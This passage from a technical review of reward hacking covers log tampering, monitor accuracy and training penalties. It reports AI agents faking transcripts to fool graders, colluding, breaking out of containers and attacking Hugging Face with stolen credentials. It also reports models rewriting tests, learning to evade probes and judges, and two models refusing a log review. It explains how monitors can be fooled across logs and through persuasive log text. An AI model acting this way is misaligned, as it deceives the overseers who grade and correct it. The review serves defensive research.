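The added facts nearly gave away the answer, yet they did not clearly help either monitor. Llama caught three more cheats but flagged twice as many honest failures. Gemini caught fewer cheats with each prompt. The numbers are small, but a lack of information can't explain the misses. A program with only two rules caught all 14 cheats from the same log and flagged one honest failure.

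That program could catch only the cheats it had rules for. Kezendirane also scripted runs with a cheat that no rule or prompt named. An agent that completes two of four required orders scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it then adds and completes two orders from outside the task, its score rises to 4/6, or 0.67. The two-rule program missed this in all 25 new runs, and so did Gemini, whichever prompt and evidence it had. Most of Gemini's explanations mentioned the extra orders but did not identify their effect on the score.

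With the host log, the Llama monitor flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 honest runs with as many unfinished orders. But every explanation it gave was that the agent had removed orders, which had not happened. A reviewer who checked those explanations against the log might have dismissed a correct alarm. Adding the state changes made this monitor flag 15 of the honest runs as well.

These were small or inexpensive models in a single artificial task, so stronger monitors may reason better about unfamiliar cheats. They would still need to know how the score is calculated.

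### The transcripts that nobody graded

Both studies assume that the log is accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their logs during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string (a flag) as proof. The instructions included a warning that any other method would fail. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reconstructs these events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

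Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they wrongly believed a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag. They looked for ways to deceive this reader, which led to the attack. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it.

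The belief also made agents wary of seeing the answers. An agent that had already seen its flag expected to be disqualified when the scorer found the flag's first appearance in the transcript. Some agents warned newcomers not to look. The prospect of log review discouraged one form of cheating but also led the agents to put much effort into disguising others.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed clear interest in altering their records, or around 50% by looser criteria. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or output differed from what had happened. All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. It found no agent that had faked a whole solution this way, and none that had managed to erase earlier entries by July 13, the end of the period it investigated.

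These percentages do not apply to OpenAI's agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts came mainly from those that used the message board, many of which had impossible tasks. The true share of falsified transcripts could be higher, since a skilful falsification would be harder to find and METR relied heavily on AI analysts (see "People reviewing logs, with and without AI help").

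Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade people. The agents also left their written reasoning unaltered and discussed the deception openly in it, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, so the agents had learned not to worry about a scorer reading it. If so, leaving the reasoning out of the reward helped keep it honest enough to reveal the tampering.

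OpenAI agrees in its technical report that the agents were mainly trying to fool automated graders, and says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Yet METR found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. These findings can both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave METR.

Agents may tamper with their logs even when log review is kept out of the reward. These agents did so because of a check that did not exist. The incident is much weaker evidence about how well falsified logs fool a scorer, because no scorer read them.

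### What makes a log trustworthy

The agent must not be able to change the log. Some of the July agents found editable logs in their own workspaces, but correctly decided that these were not the authoritative copy. A developer should keep the authoritative copy on another machine, where the recorder can add entries but not delete or replace them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends linking the entries as well. The recorder gives each entry a fingerprint calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

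hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. If an agent alters entry 50 in a log of 200, the fingerprints from 50 to 200 no longer match. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer also stores the latest fingerprint somewhere else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for this. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee studied the underlying problem in 1997, when they looked at how to protect entries made before a break-in from an intruder who later controls the machine.

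Fingerprints can show that a log entry was changed after it was written, but not whether it was true when written. In the July incident, the tools returned false outputs and the transcripts recorded them unchanged, so a chain of fingerprints would not have detected the problem. To catch this, the developer needs to compare the log with a separate record of what the commands did, such as the host's own list of running programs and changed files. The comparison helps only if the agent cannot falsify both records (see "Requiring several sources of evidence").

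Even BenchShield depends on software that an agent might take over. It relies on the operating system and the container, the sealed environment in which the agent works, to report accurately. Its recorder cannot directly capture file edits and commands inside the container, so it takes those from the stream of tool calls. Some of the July agents broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machine around them, after which a recorder on that machine could not have been trusted.

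A trustworthy log must also be complete, or at least reveal its gaps. Most of the transcripts in the July investigation lacked a little of the agent's activity, often because a container had restarted. If the recorder numbers every entry, a reader can tell when some are missing. But the developer still has to decide how to score an attempt with a gap. Accepting it would reward an agent for breaking the recorder. If it is left out of training, an agent about to fail would still do better by causing a gap, because an ordinary failure lowers the probability of the actions that led to it. Scoring every attempt with a gap as a failure removes that advantage, but it also penalises honest agents whose containers restarted.

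## People reviewing logs, with and without AI help

Even a complete log that the agent can't alter helps only if reviewers can recognise a hack in it. Reviewers have limited time, and convincing wrong answers can fool them. An agent rewarded for their approval can learn to write such answers.

### Training on human approval

Developers trained chatbots for human approval before agents with tool logs became common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects people's ability to judge the answers. Reviewers typically had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the model's RLHF training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, which asks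 questions about long texts, and by 18.3% on APPS, a set of programming problems. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed the reviewers' own tests.

A reviewer of the invoice program could make the same mistake. In ten minutes they might enter three or four invoices and check the totals by hand. If their approval is the reward, a program that gets common discounts right and rare ones wrong earns the same reward as a correct one.

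Lukas Fluri and others argue in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the 2024 experiment's result, because they made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When the critics corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The 2024 experiment is therefore better evidence that hurried reviewers accept convincing wrong answers than that ordinary training teaches models to write them.

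*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and true but misleading statements.

The reviewers in these studies judged finished answers. Someone who reads a tool log also sees how the agent reached its answer, so a wrong answer should be harder to pass off as right. But if reviewers' verdicts count towards the reward, training still favours logs that appear to show honest work to someone with ten minutes to read them.

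### Hacks that engineers dispute

Reviewers also have to agree on what a hack is. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent. Some contained one or more of 54 kinds of hack, and others contained none. Three software engineers who used coding agents every day then independently judged whether each conversation contained a hack and, if so, what kind.

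The engineers accepted about 81% of the samples. Their agreement on whether a hack was present had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers each flagged half of the trajectories, a kappa of 0.78 would mean they gave the same verdict on about 89% of them.

The reviewers rejected samples more often in the more subjective categories, such as runtime manipulation and complexity gaming. In runtime manipulation, an agent changes the environment the tests run in, for example by filling a cache with the expected results. Complexity gaming covers code that is deliberately inefficient or hard to read. An engineer would easily recognise that an agent that rewrites `verify` is cheating. But if the invoice agent caches earlier totals, the same code could be there to speed up the program or to save answers for the tests.

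Language models were also inconsistent about runtime manipulation. Repeated runs of the same model agreed about 90% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time in this category. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the definition of a hack, so a more capable reviewer would not remove it.

Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories left after they dropped the rejected samples, and 249 of those are honest. They report that people did well on both obvious and subtle hacks. But people also supplied the labels, and dropping the rejected samples removed the disputed cases, which a reviewer of real logs also has to decide.

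### Why most flags are false alarms

A developer with 100,000 trajectories can't show each one to three engineers. At ten minutes per log, one person would need more than eight working years to read them all. So a monitor screens the logs first and sends the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose 2% of the trajectories contain a hack, and the monitor catches 90% of hacks with a false positive rate of 5%.

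| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Honest trajectories | 98,000 | 4,900 | 93,100 |
| All | 100,000 | 6,700 | 93,300 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags, or 27%, are real. The monitor is right about most trajectories of each kind, but honest ones outnumber hacks by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than the hacks do. With h for the share of trajectories that contain a hack, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

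h · d / (h · d + (1 − h) · f)

The monitor still makes the job much smaller. Reviewing the flagged logs at ten minutes each would take one person about 28 weeks. Suppose that person recognises 90% of the real hacks and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. The final list then has 1,620 hacks and 490 honest trajectories, so 77% of its entries are real hacks. It omits 380 hacks, nearly a fifth of the total, because the monitor missed 200 and the reviewer dismissed 180.

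The 2% figure comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 coding sessions from real use. A language model judged whether the agent in each session had overstated its success or weakened monitoring or review without permission. In one session, the agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Among public sessions from the SWE-chat dataset, 1.9% contained a severe case of evading monitoring and 1.8% a severe case of overstating success.

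These behaviours only partly overlap with reward hacking, and the 2% rate is far from universal. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The judge's mistakes can also distort low rates. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions, those errors would account for about half of a 2% result. Zhang designed the procedure to avoid false positives in severe cases, which makes such errors less likely but leaves milder cases out of the headline figures.

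With the same monitor, the share of real flags changes greatly with how common hacks are:

| Trajectories with a hack | Hacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

A monitor that works well during a training run full of hacks can therefore overwhelm reviewers once hacks become rare.

The developer can make the monitor stricter, but it will then miss more hacks. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) shows this trade-off in a detector of deceptive answers. The detector caught about 35% of lies when no false positives were allowed, and 99.8% at a false positive rate of 25%. A log monitor with the same accuracy would flag 700 of the 2,000 hacks at the strict setting, with no false alarms. At the loose setting, it would flag all but four of the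 hacks, along with 24,500 honest trajectories.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR ran into this limit in its own evaluations, where it estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of around 5%. To find out what its monitors caught at that rate, it built MALT, a set of 10,919 agent transcripts. Contractors and METR employees checked 2,690 of them by hand. The checked transcripts include 103 in which a model hacked its task without being prompted to, and 1,014 honest ones.

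The best monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacks at a 5% false positive rate, but the monitors missed some obvious ones. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick, yet the o4-mini monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

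MALT contains about one hack for every ten honest transcripts, so at these rates 64% of a monitor's flags would be real hacks. If only 2% of transcripts contained a hack, 26% of the flags would be real.

The way METR found the hacks may also make the monitors look more accurate than they are. Its staff looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "cheat" and "exploit", and used models to pick out candidates. A hack with an ordinary score and no suspicious words was less likely to enter the collection. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed to be honest, or about 490, are mislabelled. It left these out of the accuracy figures.

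Newer models do better. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. METR published part of MALT in 2025, so some newer models may have trained on it, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

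Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. This is because a developer who knows a monitor's error rates can correct for them:

share of hacks = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the example, the monitor flags 6.7% of trajectories, so the estimate is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. This matches the true share, and nobody has to determine which flags are correct. The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. If the monitor actually flagged 6% of honest trajectories but the developer still assumed 5%, the estimate would be 3.2%.

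### Finding one command among hundreds

When a log is flagged as possibly containing a hack, a reviewer still has to find the hack. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether models can identify the exact commands involved. Their benchmark, HackBench, has 169 trajectories of agents doing machine-learning research, such as training a classifier to be as accurate as possible. The median trajectory has 264 commands, one of them a hack, and is more than a million characters long. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 12 hours to read it.

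The hacks are often hard to recognise for readers who don't understand the research. One agent added the held-out test data to its training data. Another, asked to make a language model produce text faster, returned meaningless text whenever the benchmark measured its speed. Both actions look like normal work to a reader who doesn't know how the grader calculates the score. Li and colleagues mention a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which METR needed the human maintainer to separate legitimate improvements from brittle ones.

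| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Precision and recall mean the same as they did for OpenAI's monitor earlier, but here they are calculated over single commands. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Li and colleagues calculated all three for each trajectory, then averaged each one across trajectories.

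F1 penalises false alarms as well as misses, so the best monitor's score of 65% doesn't mean that it missed a third of the hacks. If a trajectory has one hacking command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. That result is still useful to a reviewer, who can check two commands in minutes. Hacking commands that the monitor doesn't flag are a bigger concern, because few reviewers will read the other 260 commands.

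Every trajectory in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark gives no false positive rate for honest logs. Most of the hacks are also artificial. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so the researchers had a model insert hacks into 128 real trajectories and adjust the later output to match. Agents carried out the hacks in the other 41 trajectories themselves.

### Why detection rates vary so much

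Claude Opus 5 judged trajectories with 36% accuracy in the BenchShield study described earlier, but the best monitors in the MALT rerun caught nearly every hack. Better models explain little of this gap, because researchers gave the monitors different information, logs and tasks in the two studies.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports how well language-model judges did on three versions of the same trajectories from Terminal-Wrench, another collection of hacks. The agents had been prompted to hack. Their actions were identical in every version, so the comparison isolates the effect of the information available to the judges.

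| What the judge could read | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Chance of ranking a hack above an honest run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the prompt to hack | 82% | 97% |
| The agent's reasoning, with the prompt and open references to hacking removed | 62% | 95% |
| Actions and their results only | 44% | 92% |

The share of hacks caught (middle column) almost halves, while the right-hand column, a common summary of a monitor's accuracy, hardly changes. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms should therefore ask for the share caught.

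High scores can also come from clues that real logs would not contain. When the prompt to hack was left in the log, a simple program that counted the words in the first two actions ranked hacks above other runs about 97% of the time. These clues are hard to remove. After another model had rewritten the trajectories, Belenky and colleagues still flagged 34% of them for mentioning the agent's assigned role as an attacker. In MALT, by contrast, hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to how well reward hacks were detected, though METR had only a few hacks with visible reasoning to compare.

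Belenky and colleagues also trained a tiny model, with 14 million parameters, to detect the hacks. It caught 83% of them at a 5% false positive rate, for roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of a large judge, so a developer could run it on every log. But it relied on the agent's words. When the researchers removed them, it caught only 9% of the hacks, and a version trained without them caught 23%. A policy could probably evade such a model just by changing how it writes.

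The choice of honest trajectories matters as much as the choice of hacks. Terminal-Wrench used ordinary successes by agents that had not been prompted to hack. For TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues instead wrote honest trajectories that took some effort to recognise as honest. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time. This figure is an F1 score averaged over hacks and honest runs, although they call it a detection rate, so it is not comparable with METR's 87%.

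Trajectory length also matters. TRACE conversations average 26 messages, while a typical HackBench trajectory contains hundreds of commands. Li and colleagues cite two other groups who found that existing benchmarks may overestimate how well monitors perform, because the trajectories are short and the hacks lack variety.

### Four confirmed hacks in 4,352 trajectories

The number of reward hacking cases a review counts also depends on its standard of proof. The Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, audited 4,352 trajectories from work on Occamy-1.0, a model for office tasks. Simple programs first searched for known tricks and for oddities such as a high reward after very little work. Each trajectory was then reviewed in the context of its task, and every suspicious case was independently reviewed a second time. Finally, the team checked the most serious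 judgements against the raw tool calls and the grader's evidence.

The audit confirmed a hack only if a specific action had manipulated the evaluation. Cases with missing evidence stayed open for a person to examine. The audit confirmed hacks in four trajectories, fewer than one in a thousand, and all four were attempts at the same task.

A strict standard suits developers who want to repair tasks, because each confirmed case gives them something to fix. It is less suitable for estimating how common hacking is, because the count excludes unresolved cases and hacks missed at every stage, and is therefore a minimum. The team concludes that most hacking at this model's scale came from faulty tasks and graders, not from strategic deception. The concentration of cases in one task supports this, but deception is also what this kind of audit would be most likely to miss.

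### AI analysts that believed the agents

In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, AI did almost all the reading. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed teams of further agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which was too much for the investigators to check fully.

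METR lists several errors. One analyst agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors to remain in its findings.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analyst review the case. It suggested that the summary might have been too harsh because the agent had obtained approval from the message board, though that approval came from other agents there.

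Deshpande and colleagues saw the same weakness in TRACE. Models often judged a hack to be honest because the user in the conversation had accepted the work, or because the agent had disclosed a flaw in it. This gives a policy a simple way to influence its monitor through what it writes in the log. For example, the invoice agent could write that the team had agreed to replace the old tests, which would give a monitor that trusts the log a reason to clear the agent.

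METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had deliberately deceived it. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents, and reading those agents' transcripts might have encouraged an analyst to side with them. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one. They believe a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no human team could have read the material in the time available.

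To estimate how much activity the transcripts covered, METR's investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. Readers can check this kind of result without relying on an analyst's judgement. METR's summaries of what the agents intended are weaker evidence, because the analysts chose the examples and often described them too charitably.

### Hacks that no single log reveals

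Some hacks spread the evidence across several logs. Suppose several agents work on the invoice program and share a folder. One runs the hidden tests many times with slightly different totals and saves the results, which looks like debugging. Another reads the folder and puts the totals into its code, which looks like following the project's notes. A reviewer has to read both logs to see that the agents have extracted the answers.

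In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues describe a system they built called Meerkat. It groups similar trajectories, then has an AI agent search the groups for sets of trajectories that together break a rule written in plain language. In one test, an attacker had split a harmful project, such as a ransomware attack, into requests that each looked innocent. In some of the largest collections, a monitor that read one conversation at a time was almost useless, while Meerkat found more but still missed a lot.

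For reward hacking the improvement was consistent but smaller, since most hacks leave enough evidence in one log. Meerkat still found cheating in 16 of the 464 successful runs (3.4%) on CyBench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. That is about four times the estimates from earlier audits, and the researchers confirmed the cases by hand.

It also caught developers cheating. The top entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a command line, gave its model files of notes, which contained the exact answers to two tasks. Stein and colleagues replaced the runs that mentioned these files with runs by the next-best entry using the same model. The top entry's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have moved it from first place to fourteenth.

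Comparison can also help a monitor judge a single log. On TRACE, GPT-5.2's score rose from 45% to 63% when it read trajectories in groups. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no false positives but missed most hacks, improved by 34 points in groups of ten. The models identified hacks more accurately when most of the group was honest, so the method should work best early in training, before a hack has spread to most attempts. Developers could keep honest trajectories from that period to compare with later ones.

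Attackers can also try to evade a search across logs. Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat against an attacker who knew how it worked, using the harmful projects split into separate requests. They measured average precision, which is 1 when every harmful conversation ranks above every innocent one. Without an attack, it was only 0.10. Adding an innocent cover story to each request lowered it to 0.05. Adding an optimised string of text, which scattered the related requests across different groups, lowered it to 0.01, close to random ranking.

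That attack is the only test of a log monitor in this section that applied optimisation pressure, and the pressure came from an outside attacker, not from training. MALT, TRACE, Terminal-Wrench and HackBench are all fixed collections. Some of their hacks are deliberately subtle, but none of their agents learned from the verdicts of the monitors that researchers later tested. In training, hacks that a monitor missed would keep their full reward and become more common, as hardcoding did in the invoice example. METR similarly warns that MALT results may overstate how well monitors perform if models can learn to hide their intentions better.

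## Training on the hacks a check catches

When a monitor flags an attempt during training, the developer can subtract a penalty from the attempt's reward, drop the attempt from the batch, or record the flag and leave the reward unchanged. Researchers have compared these responses in experiments where they knew which attempts were hacks. The results are the best evidence that an imperfect check can reduce hacking, but in many runs the model learned to evade the check.

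### Penalising, dropping and recording

Suppose ten attempts at the invoice program consist of two honest repairs that work, six that fail, and two rewrites of `verify`. The monitor catches one rewrite and misses the other. Training reinforces each attempt in proportion to (R − b), where R is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward of the attempts that count.

| Attempt | Flag recorded only | Flagged attempt dropped | 1 point subtracted | 2 points subtracted |
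|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, works | +0.60 | +0.67 | +0.70 | +0.80 |
| Honest, fails | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Hack, caught | +0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
| Hack, missed | +0.60 | +0.67 | +0.70 | +0.80 |

If the developer only records the flag, training reinforces the caught hack as strongly as a working repair. Dropping the hack from training, which researchers call screening, prevents this but doesn't discourage the hack. Subtracting 1 point gives the caught hack the same score as an honest failure, so only a larger penalty makes cheating worse than failing. In every column, training reinforces the missed hack as strongly as a working repair. That reinforcement grows slightly once the caught hack no longer raises the average.

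The monitor's mistakes do more harm with a penalty than with screening. If it wrongly flags a working repair, screening loses a good training example, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid that repair.

### Overwriting the tests on Qwen3-4B

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports on 670 training runs. The study grew out of a smaller benchmark from December 2025. In both, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes Python solutions to medium and hard LeetCode programming problems without any written reasoning. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests` will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines its own `run_tests`, that function replaces the real one.

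The prompt doesn't mention this loophole. Before training, the model exploited it or tried to in 0.09% of answers. In the December runs, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 updates. By the end, it hacked 79% of the test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Some of its replacement tests returned immediately, and others printed results without checking them.

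In the December benchmark, the researchers tested each intervention in three runs. They could build a perfect monitor because they could run the real tests. With that monitor, a penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

The researchers then made the monitor less accurate by flipping its verdicts at random, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time. Penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did, but they harmed coding skill more. Across all the monitors, screening left the model about 2.3 percentage points better at coding than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy.

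The next runs used two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It judged only 80% of attempts correctly during training, yet no run with a probe penalty learned to hack, while one of the three runs with probe screening did. The other was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right about half the time during training. It flagged most real hacks but also a lot of honest work, so penalties based on it reduced hacking but hurt coding skill. Screening with the judge failed in two of three runs.

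Three runs are too few to rank monitors by accuracy. Hacking exceeded 20% in only one penalised run, which used the monitor with 90% accuracy rather than the one with 70%.

### Why some of the runs failed

That run failed because the penalty was too small. A correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for code in the right format, and the penalty was 3. With 90% detection, a hack earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

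An honest failure earned 0.5, so hacking was still the better choice on a problem the model couldn't solve. This is the incentive inequality from "Why a rewarded check becomes a target". A penalty of 4 would have lowered the hack's average reward to −0.1.

The break-even point depends on how often the model solves the problem. If the monitor also wrongly penalises a tenth of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 3s on average, where s is the chance of solving the problem. That exceeds the 0.8 from hacking only if s is above 20%. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start, so many of them were hard enough to make hacking worthwhile.

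Screening failed in one run because the probe flagged more than half of all attempts, many of them honest. So few attempts remained that the hacks it missed dominated the update, and hacking spread within a few steps.

Some models also seemed to learn the monitor's weaknesses. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. In one run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the monitor was wrong more often than right at that length. In another run, the hacks it missed contained more comments that misdescribed the code. The researchers considered the evidence on comments tentative, and the later study tested their effect properly.

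### Asking for the hack during training

The December benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor. The developer trains the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack only when asked to.

One prompt stated that the model's only objective was to pass the evaluation tests, and another explained how to replace those tests. Models learned to hack during training in nearly all the runs, as intended. Without the instruction, some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost as much as they would have without inoculation. Combining the two prompts gave the best protection but also reduced coding skill the most.

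A developer could write that combination only after finding the loophole it describes, and could then close the loophole. The December benchmark did not test whether inoculation stops a model that learns to hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, a question on which Anthropic researchers had reported better results.

### Ten runs and harder tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the ICLR 2026 version of the benchmark, added a medical conversation task that partly rewards the model for agreeing with the patient. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, but results varied a lot between training runs.

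The November 2026 study dealt with this by repeating every experiment ten times, and it doubled training on the coding task to 400 updates. Its first result was much less encouraging, as most runs still hacked when the penalty was based on a probe or on Qwen3 235B, a larger model acting as judge. Models trained with the probe penalty were slightly worse at coding than before training.

The December probe probably did better because it was trained on answers from models that had already found this loophole, while the November probe was trained on general examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, it again suppressed hacking. A developer could copy this by letting a model hack in a trial run, training a probe on the results and starting again. However, the developer would have to pay for the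 trial run. In runs that presented the problems in a new order, the model also still learned to change its activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

Accuracy measured beforehand was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. Simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors because they follow no pattern, but it learns to exploit the mistakes that real monitors make repeatedly.

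With the probe penalty, the model first used hacks that the probe already misjudged. After hacking had become common, the model's activations changed so that the same text received a lower score from the probe. The training algorithm received only the reward, so a model can learn to evade a probe without direct access to it.

When trained with the judge, the model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. In monitored runs, 29% of hacks came with an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each in unmonitored runs. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the failure. The judge's instructions had also included a warning that comments and explanations might not be faithful.

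More capable judges held up better. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

### How hard to push

When the penalty was weak, the model could gain reward by hacking without evading the monitor. Across runs, hacking became less common as the monitor's share of the reward grew, with a correlation of −0.65. A larger share also tended to produce more probe evasion, but that correlation was much weaker, at −0.24.

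The most extreme setting subtracted a penalty proportional to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of runs at this setting, the model stopped trying to solve problems. It returned its input unchanged or printed "Hello, world!", because a harmless wrong answer avoided the penalty. Wong and colleagues count these runs as monitor evasion, although a developer would notice the failure immediately.

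Screening removed the pressure on the model's activations, and the probe's scores stopped drifting. The model could still learn hacks that the probe had misjudged from the beginning. Screening brought no benefit for the language-model judge.

Easier problems helped with and without a monitor. On the original problems, every unmonitored run learned to hack. When the researchers chose problems that the model could already solve about half the time, 60% of unmonitored runs did. Doubling the length of those runs to 800 updates hardly changed the hacking rate, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. The result fits the break-even calculation.

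### Perfect labels that allowed hacking

Hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs screened with perfect labels. The labels were perfect by the researchers' definition of a hack, which covered only wrong answers that replaced the tests. Answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the batch with their full reward.

Training therefore kept reinforcing the habit of replacing tests. Screening removed wrong answers that replaced the tests, but it never penalized them more than other wrong answers. Eventually the model replaced the tests in most of its answers, and hacks appeared faster than screening could discourage the habit. For the invoice program, the monitor should flag any rewrite of `verify`, even if the agent also fixed the discounts or the rewrite failed.

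Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this principle in *HACKTRACE*. They labelled attempted shortcuts, whether or not they worked, in 173,561 coding trajectories from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used the labels to train a monitor on the model's internal states. With strong penalties based on this monitor, the share of passing solutions obtained by cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The monitor remained accurate as the policy changed, and the policy kept producing honest, correct solutions.

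### Medical advice and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues then tested their lessons on two tasks where there is no one forbidden action to detect. In the medical task, patients end their questions by suggesting a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. In the other task, the model writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of factual claims. Without a monitor, the model learned to invent facts.

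The researchers made the monitors more sensitive and the problems easier, chose a stronger judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table shows the change in hacking compared with unmonitored training.

| Task | Monitor | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
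| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

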